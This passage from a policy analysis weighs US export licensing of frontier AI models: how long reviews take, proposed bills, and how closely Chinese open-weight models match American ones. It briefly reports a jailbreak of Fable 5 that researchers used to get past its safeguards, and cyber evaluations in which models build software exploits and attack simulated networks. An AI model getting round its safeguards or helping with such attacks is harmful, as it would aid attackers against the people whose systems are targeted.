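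A country seeking self-sufficiency builds its own capacity, though it may still buy American products. Controls can encourage this, but governments also have their own reasons for it. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, report that after Washington approved limited sales of Nvidia's H200 chips, Beijing discouraged its labs from buying them, although they were better than the Chinese chips available. Nvidia lost those sales because of Chinese industrial policy, while the US was loosening its control.

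Offshoring occurs when American firms move their own work abroad. The firm keeps its customers, but the jobs leave and its data centers come under another government's jurisdiction. Senators Warren, a Democrat, and Rounds, a Republican, argue that export controls discourage offshoring. Anthropic made the same point about data centers, which subsidies and cheap energy could otherwise draw overseas. A limit on chip exports may therefore reduce offshoring while increasing displacement.

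A customer hedges when it adds a second supplier as insurance. The American developer keeps the account and loses only the work that the customer moves to the second supplier. Gioino describes how DoorDash, the delivery company, plans to keep its most sensitive tasks with an American provider and give routine analysis to Chinese open-weight models. DoorDash's reason is price, so the case shows how companies divide their work but not that licensing causes them to do it.

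Hedging with a Chinese supplier also has risks. Bresnick says there is already talk of China denying foreigners its most advanced models. A company that had downloaded an earlier version could keep running it but would stop getting improvements.

### Licensing and domestic regulation

Some people make a broader, separate argument that almost any safety rule for American developers helps China compete, because Chinese developers will not follow it. Export licensing determines who may use a model, while a domestic safety rule determines what a developer must do regardless of who its customers are, so someone can consistently oppose one and support the other.

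Graylin, a fellow at Stanford, and Rosenwasser, a former budget official in US intelligence, make this argument in Lawfare, a publication on national security law. They describe two fallacies in American policy.

Some critics of licensing call it a fallacy that denying rivals access keeps the United States ahead. They concede that a model with strong hacking abilities could help a hostile actor if its safeguards failed, but they think that withdrawing a service overnight teaches foreign governments and businesses that American AI is a risk. They cite three foreign releases soon after the June letter. The Chinese lab Z.ai released a downloadable model the next day, and Rio de Janeiro's city government released one built on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, a day after that. The Japanese lab Sakana also released a model, which it advertised as offering "frontier capability without the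 risk of export controls".

They treat all three releases as responses to the American action. The advertising may well have been a response, but developers need more than a day or two to train a serious model, so at least the first two must already have been under way. The episode shows that foreign developers saw a selling point, but not how many customers they won with it.

Graylin and Rosenwasser also argue that a ban on foreign nationals bars most engineers at American labs from access to their own models, since up to 70% of technical staff at the leading labs are foreign-born. This overstates the effect, because the foreign-born include naturalized citizens and permanent residents, whom the deemed-export rule does not cover.

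The second alleged fallacy is that regulating AI at home would hold the United States back. Critics of this claim reply that China already requires a security assessment before a developer offers an AI service to the public, and that its industry still moves quickly. This weakens the broader claim, but it also weakens premise 4, because users who switched to Chinese models would not be moving to developers without rules. How much it weakens premise 4 depends largely on whether the Chinese rules protect foreigners who download the weights.

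Graylin and Rosenwasser's two positions fit together best if unreliability drives customers away. If delay matters more, a mandatory domestic test before release could have the same effect as a licence, because foreign customers would wait just as long. Graylin and Rosenwasser blur the distinction between testing and export licensing when they discuss Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had endorsed binding tests before release and a government power to block unsafe models. They write that the administration "invoked exactly that authority" against Anthropic days later, but Commerce used export law, through a private letter about foreign users, after the models were on sale.

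## How long licensing delays a release

Critics of licensing say that it delays releases or makes access unpredictable. BIS has long published average licence processing times, but they mostly cover goods such as chips and firearms. Officials have so far held up very few AI models, and they did so outside the ordinary licensing process. These delays have been much shorter than those for chips, but harder to predict.

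### The ordinary timetable

President Clinton's *Executive Order 12981* (1995) set the basic deadline, which requires the government to decide an application or refer it to the president within 90 days of registering it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Procedures for processing license applications* divides that period into steps.

| Step | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| BIS checks the application and refers it to other departments | 9 | 9 |
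| Those departments recommend approval or denial | 30 | 39 |
| If they disagree, the chair of an interagency Operating Committee decides | 14 | 53 |
| A department may appeal | 5 | 58 |
| A more senior committee, the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, votes | 11 | 69 |
| A department may appeal again | 5 | 74 |
| A cabinet-level review board votes | 11 | 85 |
| A department may appeal to the president | 5 | 90 |

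An application that no department opposes should therefore take 39 days at most. A department that gives no reasoned recommendation within its 30 days counts as having no objection, so it can't block an application by ignoring it. But an application isn't automatically approved under either text when BIS runs past 90 days, and Clinton's order expressly gives applicants no right to sue over the delay.

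A review can also take much longer than 90 calendar days, because the clock stops while an applicant answers questions, officials check a foreign buyer's reliability, or the US government consults other governments where an agreement requires it. BIS and many of its critics call the limit "statutory", but Congress did not make it binding. The 2018 Act, as published on govinfo, contains only a "sense of Congress" that licensing should follow Clinton's procedures.

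### BIS's processing times

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took an average of 38 days per application in fiscal year 2023 and denied 2% of 37,943 applications, according to MarineLink, so the main burden of licensing for most applicants was the wait. The average rose to 60 days in 2024 and 62 days in 2025, when BIS processed about 30,500 applications, according to its *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025.

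Senator Warren and BIS each choose comparisons that suit them. In a July letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Warren compared the 62 days with the 38 and blamed the current leadership of BIS. She left out the 60 days for 2024, so her comparison does not show that nearly all of the increase came before President Trump returned to office. BIS describes 62 days as expeditious, although Congress said that 30 days should be normal. BIS also points to a 43-day government shutdown in late 2025.

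A bigger weakness of the average is that BIS calculates it only from the applications it has processed. If officials clear easy applications in 30 days and set the difficult ones aside, the average falls to 30 days while the difficult ones remain pending indefinitely.

Two surveys suggest that many applications wait months for a decision. *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, from the think tank CSIS, reports a survey of 31 exporters in early 2026. Of those who answered a question about their average review time, 56% put it above 180 days and only 22% put it within the 90-day limit. The US-China Business Council, which represents American companies that trade with China, surveyed 31 firms in July. *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (Zheng, 2026) reports that 66% had licences pending for at least three months and 31% had some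 pending for one to two years.

The surveyed firms aren't typical exporters. Trade associations distributed the CSIS survey, about two-thirds of the respondents were in the chip industry, and companies with bad experiences had more reason to reply. Sales to China also attract more scrutiny. Firms that listed China as a main market reported a median of 210 days, compared with 135 for the others, though there were only seven of those. The surveys are better evidence that some applications take most of a year than of how long an ordinary one takes.

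The most detailed account of the slowdown, repeated by other outlets, is Bloomberg's *Trump's AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026), which TTNews reprinted in full as *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. Licences to send chips to allies such as Canada, Japan and the UK took an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025, according to figures the Semiconductor Industry Association collected from its members. A person familiar with BIS's operations replied that such sales need a licence only if the item could be used in missiles or the buyer is on a blacklist. If so, the 76-day average covers only unusually sensitive sales, and most chips went to allies without any wait for a licence.

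Bloomberg found that nearly a fifth of the 218 employees in the unit that handles applications had left, and some of its sources said the losses included at least 15 licensing officers. Across BIS, staff fell by 101, or 19%, after 2024. The GAO found that the agency's funded positions had risen from 403 in 2013 to 585 in 2024, although BIS had not worked out its long-term staffing needs. BIS won a 23% budget increase for 2026, but most of the new money is for enforcement rather than licensing officers.

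Staffing may not be the main cause. Several people told Bloomberg that Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every licence, and that Lutnick often demanded the final say. The person familiar with BIS's operations denied that closer control had caused a backlog and said applications had fallen by 15% in 2025. That decline would explain much of the drop in the number processed. A White House spokesman said officials had stopped "rubberstamping" decisions that affect national security. Some of the delay may therefore be deliberate, and could be worthwhile if closer review stops sales that earlier officials would have wrongly approved.

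### The delays that models have met

A developer that had to apply for licences would join this queue. Anthropic's models became available again without waiting in it because Lutnick exempted some customers and then dropped the requirement.

Fable 5 was unavailable for 18 days if counted to the end of the controls on 30 June, as Rasser does, or 19 if counted to the day users regained access, as De Mooy (2026) does in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. GPT-5.6's 13 days are a clearer case of a release delay, because Fable 5 was withdrawn after its release.

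Both delays were much shorter than the average processing time for a licence application, but the two companies had unusual access to senior officials. Lutnick handled Anthropic's case himself while more than a hundred executives lobbied him. A small developer would probably find it harder to get a cabinet secretary's attention, and so might wait longer under the same rules.

Government testing also doesn't have to delay a release, because a developer can share a nearly finished model and run its own last tests at the same time. If OpenAI was still finishing GPT-5.6 during the month it was showing the models to officials, the review delayed the release by 13 days, not 43. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*.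 Developers often gave it versions with reduced safeguards so that evaluators could test what the underlying model could do.

### The voluntary framework from August to December

Trump's June executive order provides for a voluntary review of up to 30 days before a model is released to trusted partners, so a public launch could come later still. GPT-5.6's 13-day wait came after its first partners had the model, and the order sets no limit for that stage. De Mooy, an AI governance consultant, concludes from this episode that nobody has defined when the review period starts, what justifies extending it or what happens when it expires.

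The framework might have settled those questions, but the White House kept it secret. In late July, the review process and the definition of a frontier model were still unclear (Hess, 2026, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*). An official confirmed to reporters that the administration had finished the framework by its 1 August deadline and said the White House would discuss it with companies that week (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). But the White House refused to disclose what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

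In August, officials previewed the framework to selected technology companies, generally leaving out smaller and open-source developers. In September, more than 25 organizations from the left and right asked the White House to publish it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes their argument that secrecy helps the largest labs, which know the rules. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed the unknowns, including which models the framework covers and whether a developer in the program may share its model with foreign governments.

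Outsiders cannot tell how long reviews under the framework take or how many models have gone through one. De Mooy reports that the administration told CAISI in June to stop publishing its model assessments. An executive order sets a 30-day limit, but the average review could be much shorter. It could also be longer if officials ask for extensions, since a company that wants good relations with the government may not refuse.

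*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, also treats the arrangement as licensing in practice, though it concedes that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate. It warns that secret criteria would let a president hold back one company's model while clearing a competitor's. This abuse is hypothetical, but developers would have difficulty detecting it without published standards to compare their treatment against.

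The administration has since added a separate agreement with developers, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic on 3 December to set dates for it. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. These deadlines cover how companies monitor their own models and do not add a waiting period before release.

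### Whether delays add up

Suppose a developer finishes a new model every 60 days, and the government holds each one for 30 days. The first model is ready on day 0 and comes out on day 30. The tenth is ready on day 540 and comes out on day 570. The tenth model is only 30 days late, even though the ten holds add up to 300 days, because the developer worked on each new model while the last one was waiting. The public frontier, the best model people can use, stays 30 days behind where it would have been.

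A fixed delay can put the public further behind as progress speeds up. With a 30-day delay, the public is one model behind half the time if a new model comes out every 60 days, and always two models behind if one comes out every 15 days.

Delays accumulate if each hold also slows work on the next model. If each 30-day hold pushes back the completion of the next model by *k* days, the tenth model comes out 30 + 9*k* days late. That is 57 days if *k* is 3. The delay would reach 300 days only if *k* were 30, meaning the developer did no useful work on its next model during any hold.

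There is little direct evidence about *k* for AI models. A hold could slow development by reducing revenue, and exporters of other products report losses. In the CSIS survey, 54% of respondents had lost business or contracts because of licensing delays. Zheng reports that 36% of the firms in her survey had lost at least tens of millions of dollars. She argues that this squeezes research budgets, but gives no figure for how much research firms cut. An AI developer is in a better position than a chip maker whose order is stuck, because it can keep selling its previous model.

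A delay could also deprive a developer of feedback from users, who find faults that it missed. A staged release preserves some of this feedback. About 20 companies were using GPT-5.6 during its hold, though they would not have found everything that millions of users might. Officials and outside testers also supply feedback. The classifier that Anthropic built during its 18 days improved its safeguards, but building it probably took staff away from other work.

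If a hold leaves a developer unsure when it can release a model, the developer may also postpone hiring, buying computing power or starting the next training run. The CSIS survey found similar changes among exporters, with 20% restructuring their operations to avoid items in certain control categories. It did not measure how an AI developer would respond to a month's delay.

The better evidence concerns restrictions on a developer's own staff. About a third of the firms in Zheng's survey complained of delays in deemed export licences, and some described trouble recruiting foreign nationals and staffing research projects. Respondents to the CSIS survey also reported particularly long waits for these licences. The June letter imposed the same kind of restriction on Anthropic's foreign employees. A hold that applies only to customers probably has a small *k*, but one that keeps researchers from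 using their best model could considerably slow development of the next one, especially if they use the model to write code.

### Why uncertainty can cost more than a known delay

Developers and their customers can plan around a delay of known length. If every review takes 30 days, a developer can submit its model 30 days before it expects to finish its own tests, and the review may not delay the release at all. A bank that wants to build a product on the model can schedule the product's launch around the expected release date.

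If half of reviews end immediately and the other half take 60 days, the average is still 30 days, but the bank has to plan for 60 or accept an even chance of missing its launch date. The uncertainty also hurts companies whose models clear review immediately, because their customers could not have known in advance how long the review would take.

Several firms in the CSIS survey had stopped pursuing some opportunities because licensing times were too unpredictable. Some had hired law firms with personal connections to BIS officials just to learn the status of an application. According to people who spoke to Bloomberg, Kessler responded to complaints by saying that companies should call him to get a licence approved. That may work for a large chip maker, but a smaller company may not know whom to call.

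A withdrawal is harder to plan for than a delay. De Mooy points out that universities, health systems and banks that depend on a frontier model learned in June that the government could switch it off without published criteria or a defined way to get it back. These customers have reason to hedge even if no withdrawal happens again.

A fixed period could lengthen some reviews, because officials who are allowed 30 days may come to use all of them. GPT-5.6 would have waited 17 days longer if its review had taken 30 days. Public criteria may also show developers how to stay just below them. De Mooy replies that export rules have long included public thresholds, such as the length of encryption keys, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. She would do the same for AI and update the thresholds as models change. Developers would then be more certain whether a review applies,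 but they still could not predict its result.

### Proposals to limit the delay

The American AI Security Act sets the clearest time limit. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the bill on 10 November. According to MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology, developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to covered models before release and again after substantial changes. The agency would have 30 days to look for capabilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and could extend the review by another 30. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model.

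That last rule is the opposite of export licensing, where an applicant has to keep waiting when BIS is late. It also gives the agency a reason to finish on time, although an understaffed reviewer might let a dangerous model through by default. The limit doesn't cap the total delay, since a developer would generally have to implement the agency's recommendations before release, and that could take longer than the review. Frequent reviews of modified models could also slow routine improvements, depending on how regulators define a substantial change. The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees, and Gottheimer was still arguing for it on 17 November.

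Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, cites a Reuters report that Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were drafting a bill to give the government a broader power to block certain models it judged unsafe. A company could challenge the decision in federal court. The senators had published no text by 14 September, and the reported terms did not include a time limit for review. A right to sue would help a developer facing an indefinite block more than one facing a two-week delay, which would probably be over before a judge ruled.

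The FRONTIER Act, which Republican Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in June, would require audits, safety assessments and incident reports, and let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The bill would not delay most releases, but customers would still face some risk of a model being withdrawn suddenly. It had 11 co-sponsors from both parties in mid-November. By 1 December its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, was rewriting it and might go ahead without Obernolte, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her version would expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors.

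Anthropic has circulated a narrower proposal, a draft bill under which only a federal judge could halt a model, at the Commerce Department's request. The government would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) described it in early November as an early, private draft. Requiring a judge's approval would protect developers from an order like the June letter, which is presumably part of the appeal for Anthropic. But if the danger were real, the model would stay available while officials persuaded a court.

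Rasser proposes an AI security review agency created by statute, with emergency powers designed for AI and safeguards against capture by industry or politicians. He would apply the same process to every developer whose model raises comparable national security questions. He also wants allied governments eventually to recognize one another's reviews, which could spare developers a separate wait in each country. His July article does not set a maximum review time.

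None of these proposals had become law by late November, when Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* described federal safeguards as still largely voluntary. Any of the bills that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, so Thune will no longer be majority leader and Cruz will no longer chair the committee that would have handled the Senate bill. Trump can still veto whatever the new Congress passes.

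## Whether foreign developers can supply what is withheld

Fable 5 was off the market for 18 days, and most of OpenAI's customers waited 13 days for GPT-5.6. Foreign developers could gain from these gaps only if they had comparable models to offer. In export law this is known as foreign availability, and there is a procedure for establishing it. The procedure suits machinery better than AI models, but its criteria help define "comparable."

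### The legal test

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria* sets four criteria, and an item has to meet all of them:

- **Available in fact.** The destination country makes the item or can get it from a third country.
- **Non-US source.** The supplier is outside American jurisdiction.
- **Sufficient quantity.** There is enough of the item to defeat the purpose of the control. For China and other listed countries, this means enough to meet their military needs, so that American exports would add little.
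- **Comparable quality.** The foreign item fits the control list's description and resembles the American one in function, technological approach, performance, service life and any other attribute relevant to the purpose of the control.

A company that BIS has refused a licence has 90 days to ask for an assessment of whether foreign suppliers could provide the item for that sale. Anyone can ask BIS at any time to drop a control altogether. Useful evidence includes sales receipts, catalogs and laboratory comparisons. If BIS finds the evidence sufficient, it announces an assessment and consults the Defense and State Departments and the intelligence agencies. The Commerce Secretary must decide within four months.

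If the Secretary finds foreign availability, Commerce lifts the control or approves the licence, unless the president overrides the finding on national security grounds. An override lasts six months, and the president can extend it by up to 12 more months while the government negotiates with the supplier's country to cut off the supply. If the negotiations fail, BIS has to drop the control.

Companies have hardly ever used the foreign availability procedure successfully. In July 2014 the trade association SEMI asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to remove export controls on a type of etching machine, which cuts circuit patterns into chips, because China could already make its own. BIS opened an assessment that September, the first of its kind in more than 20 years according to Electronic Design's *SEMI wins semiconductor etch equipment export control ruling*. BIS's *Notice of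 Foreign Availability Determination* announced in February 2015 that foreign availability existed. BIS did not lift the controls immediately, but sent the State Department a proposal, the usual first step toward getting partner governments to agree. BIS lists no other case on its page about the program.

The procedure would probably not have helped Anthropic in June. It covers only items controlled for national security purposes, and it still rests on the Export Administration Act, the predecessor to the 2018 Act. Lutnick's letter relied on controls aimed at military intelligence and emerging technology, so BIS could have argued that the procedure did not apply. A four-month assessment would also have finished more than three months after the control ended.

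### Applying the test to AI models

Chinese open-weight models can easily meet two of the criteria. Moonshot AI, Z.ai and DeepSeek are all outside American jurisdiction, and anyone can download a model once its developer publishes the weights. Developers sometimes announce a model before publishing its weights, though. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 while it finished safety work, according to Abdullahi's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. The research firm RedMonk finds that such delays are getting longer, increasingly for commercial reasons, as @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* reports. Until the weights are published, customers can usually use the model through the developer's own service.

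Quantity is more complicated because copying a model costs almost nothing, but running a large one takes a lot of hardware. A Mozilla study, reported in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, found that Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes and that a suggested setup for serving it uses at least 64 AI chips. On the general index Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 below. Most customers who want the strongest Chinese models therefore depend on someone with a data center. A foreign military has less trouble, since it needs only one copy and a few racks of servers. The legal definition of sufficient quantity is based on military needs when the destination is China, so it is easier to satisfy than a commercial one.

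Most of the dispute is over whether foreign models are of comparable quality, and the answer depends on whether a customer or a government is judging. RedMonk argues that a model only has to be good enough to be useful to matter commercially, and it thinks open-weight models reached that level between April and July 2026. A government that restricts a model because it can hack should instead ask whether a foreign model is as good at hacking.

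### How researchers measure the gap

Researchers usually express the capability gap in months, counting back to when a leading closed model first performed as well as the open-weight model does now.

CAISI (2026) applied this to DeepSeek V4 Pro in an evaluation released on 1 May. It ran nine benchmarks, or standard tests, covering cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. To combine the results it borrowed a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

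1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimated the model abilities that best fitted all the results, giving each of the five fields equal weight, on a scale like chess ratings, where 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of success. A model has an even chance on a task whose difficulty equals its ability. DeepSeek V4 Pro got 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 1260, so DeepSeek's model would succeed about 7% of the time on a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time. DeepSeek's model performed much like GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

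CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used the same method and also rated the model's cyber ability separately. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, CAISI's British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), tested GLM-5.2 on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and on longer attacks on simulated networks.

The research group Epoch AI keeps its own indexes of general and cyber ability. In October it rated GLM-5.3 the best open-weight model on the cyber index (*Open-weight models*).

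HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* describes a simpler method used by Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who researches language models. He compares models on a single version of a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, so that changes to the index cannot distort comparisons over time. For each open-weight model, he counts the days from the release of the first public closed model that scored at least as high to the release of the open weights. *How far behind is open-source AI?* makes a similar comparison with an Artificial Analysis index.

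| Chinese model | What was measured | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Tests that DeepSeek chose | about 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | General index, *How far behind is open-source AI?* | 2.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine benchmarks, CAISI | about 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | General index, *How far behind is open-source AI?* | 3.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | Overall ability, CAISI | about 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | Cyber ability, CAISI | about 4 |
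| GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks, AISI | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack, AISI | just under 7 |
| GLM-5.3 | Cyber index, Epoch AI | 6–7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Fixed general index, Raschka | 2 at release, 3 on 3 December |

### Why the answers differ

DeepSeek V4 Pro was two months behind leading US models according to DeepSeek's results and eight months behind according to CAISI's, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Part of the explanation is that developers can train toward public benchmarks, and the questions can leak into training data. *How far behind are open models?* compared scores on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 4–6 months on the public ones and 8–10 months on the private ones. DeepSeek also chose which results to report, whereas CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing any results. CAISI is part of the US government, which has an interest in the US being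 ahead, but the comparison of public and private benchmarks supports its larger estimate.

Some tests have also become too easy to separate the best models. On three sets of competition mathematics problems, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96% or 97% and GPT-5.5 scored between 96% and 100%. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in a different programming language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. An index that includes many easy tests will make the gap look small.

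The gap tends to be wider on longer tasks. GLM-5.2 matched four-month-old models on AISI's short tasks but only a seven-month-old one on the simulated network. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests, and it can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. Mozilla estimated the gap at 4.4 months, using data from the research nonprofit METR on how long a task models can finish. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but its estimate is close to the four-month average that Epoch AI found for general ability between January and May.

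The size of the gap also depends on when it is measured. Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind on 3 December, although the model had not changed. A gap measured this way grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model, then drops. Both figures are correct, so a critic or defender of licensing could quote whichever better suited their argument.

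### Kimi K3 and hacking

The gap between Chinese and American models depends on the task, and the clearest case is Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July. National Law Review reports that it beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 to first place on a major coding leaderboard, which no Chinese model had done before. Mint's *America’s AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* called it only slightly less capable than the best American models. A week after the release, the British and American institutes' *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported much weaker results for its hacking ability.

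ExploitBench tests models on 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. It earns credit for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program to running the attacker's code on the target machine. Kimi K3 scored 32%, and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 did not reach the last stage on any of the flaws, while the most capable models reached it on an average of 20.

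The other test was a simulated company network with about 20 machines, which an attacker takes over in 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, and the two strongest closed models did so in six and seven of theirs.

The institutes reasonably called these results preliminary. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run, so the model's overall cyber rating comes from ExploitBench alone and has a wide margin of error. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had deliberately included a route in. The single completed attack shows that Kimi K3 can sometimes take over a small, badly defended network once someone has given it a way in.

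The institutes also switched off the American models' outer safeguards, such as classifiers, to measure the models' full capabilities. Ordinary customers get those models with the safeguards on, while Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The gap in the help an attacker could get was therefore smaller than the gap in ability, unless the attacker had a good jailbreak.

Open-weight models improved quickly after that. In late October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had built working attacks on six releases of Firefox, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. On Moonshot's own test of recently discovered flaws, Kimi K3 scored 33.3% and its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%, according to kv.by's *Moonshot AI выпустила ИИ-модель Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Moonshot then removed cybersecurity material from the training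 of the version whose weights it planned to publish, and that version scored 81.0%. No common test connects these results to the July ones, so they don't show how far K3.1 Pro trails the best American models at hacking, but they do make Kimi K3's zero out of 41 look out of date.

### Comparing the delay with the lead

If an American model would have stayed ahead of every foreign model for 93 days and the government holds it for 30, its developer has 63 days left to sell it before a foreign model matches it. The table shows the share of the lead a hold uses up for Kimi K3.1 Pro's two gaps and for a seven-month gap like the upper end of the recent cyber estimates.

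| Length of hold | 64-day lead | 93-day lead | Seven-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 days, as for GPT-5.6 | 20% | 14% | 6% |
| 30 days, the limit in the June order | 47% | 32% | 14% |
| 60 days | 94% | 65% | 28% |

A 60-day hold thus uses up about two thirds of a three-month lead but less than a third of a seven-month one. BIS took a similar time, 62 days on average, to process a licence application in 2025. If AI models had gone through ordinary licensing at that speed, the general lead over Kimi K3.1 Pro at its release would have almost disappeared before the American model reached the market. The holds of June and July were too short to have a comparable effect.

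The table assumes that US actions don't affect foreign developers' schedules, but some of those developers may depend on American models. In late July the White House stepped up its accusations that Chinese companies were improperly distilling American models, according to @IT. A developer can't distill a model it has no access to, so a hold would also delay distillation, and the lead would shrink by less than the table suggests. Restrictions on Chinese developers' access to chips might also lengthen the lead over time.

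Customers who lose the best American model can also switch to the second best, as they could in June. While Fable 5 was unavailable, the best open-weight model was GLM-5.2, which CAISI rated close in overall ability to GPT-5.2, an American model from the previous December. GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, against 61% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 78% for GPT-5.5, neither of which the June letter restricted. Foreign developers could offer a lower price and access that the United States could not cut off, but the available American substitutes were more capable. Kimi K3 came out two weeks after the controls on Fable 5 ended.

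If a similar hold were imposed now, customers would have closer substitutes. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the current Artificial Analysis index when it was announced in the autumn. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 led with 58, and two other American models scored 56. A customer who lost Opus 5.5 that week could have switched to an American or Chinese model with only a slightly lower score. The case for premise 2 is therefore considerably stronger in December than in June, at least for general work.

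### When the withheld ability has no foreign equal

The government usually holds back a model because of one thing it can do, whereas comparing delay with lead treats ability as a single quantity. It held back Mythos 5 because the model could find and exploit software flaws. An earlier version, Mythos Preview, scored 57% on ExploitBench in CAISI's tests, against 38% for Opus 4.8 and 21% for GLM-5.2. In the month of the letter, foreign developers had nothing close to Mythos for hacking, though they had good substitutes for much of the ordinary coding and writing people did with Fable 5.

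The current American lead, measured in months, is a poor guide to how long foreign developers will take to match a withheld ability. It is based on the age of the American model that a foreign one has already matched, and the next advance may be harder or easier to match. AISI counts the April releases of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 among the biggest jumps in cyber ability it has seen, and warns that its 4–7 month estimate does not predict when open-weight models will match them.

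Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued on 26 June that open-weight models had closed the gap and that restricting Mythos no longer mattered much. The July results count against this claim, since Kimi K3 could not complete a single attack on V8, but it has held up better as a forecast, given GLM-5.3's results against Firefox by October. Even if foreign developers reach the same ability within months, a control can still give people time to fix their software. AISI describes the gap as a preparation window for defenders who have access to the best closed models. Foreign defenders lose part of that window if the control also denies them access.

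The government's position is stronger on Mythos 5 than on Fable 5. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to a small group of partners, so restricting it pushed few customers toward foreign developers, and none of those developers could supply the ability that worried officials. Fable 5 had a mass market, and the dispute was over whether a jailbreak had given its users access to anything dangerous.

Anthropic answered that other public models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could already do what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do. Only Kimi K2.7 would help Anthropic under the legal test, because an American model is not a foreign source. But if Anthropic is right, Haiku 4.5 undermines the government's case just as much, because a foreign intelligence officer who could not use Fable 5 could have got the same help from this cheaper model, which Commerce had left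 on sale. Withdrawing Fable 5 would then have kept nothing in Amazon's report out of foreign hands. This objection concerns whether the control did any good, and it would hold even if China had no AI industry and no customer had moved abroad.

The government can reply that these tests did not show what else the jailbreak might unlock. The model underlying Fable 5 was as capable as Mythos 5, so it might have helped with much harder requests than Haiku 4.5 could handle. The value of the June control therefore depends on how much users could have done with the jailbreak, and the government has published nothing that would let outsiders check.

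## Whether users switch to foreign models and stay

Chinese models' share of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to many AI models, rose from about 1% in late 2024 to more than 60% by July 2026. Most of the rise came before the June restrictions, and price explains much of it. People often cite these figures to show that users are moving to foreign developers, and some users probably are.

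### Reactions to the June shutdown

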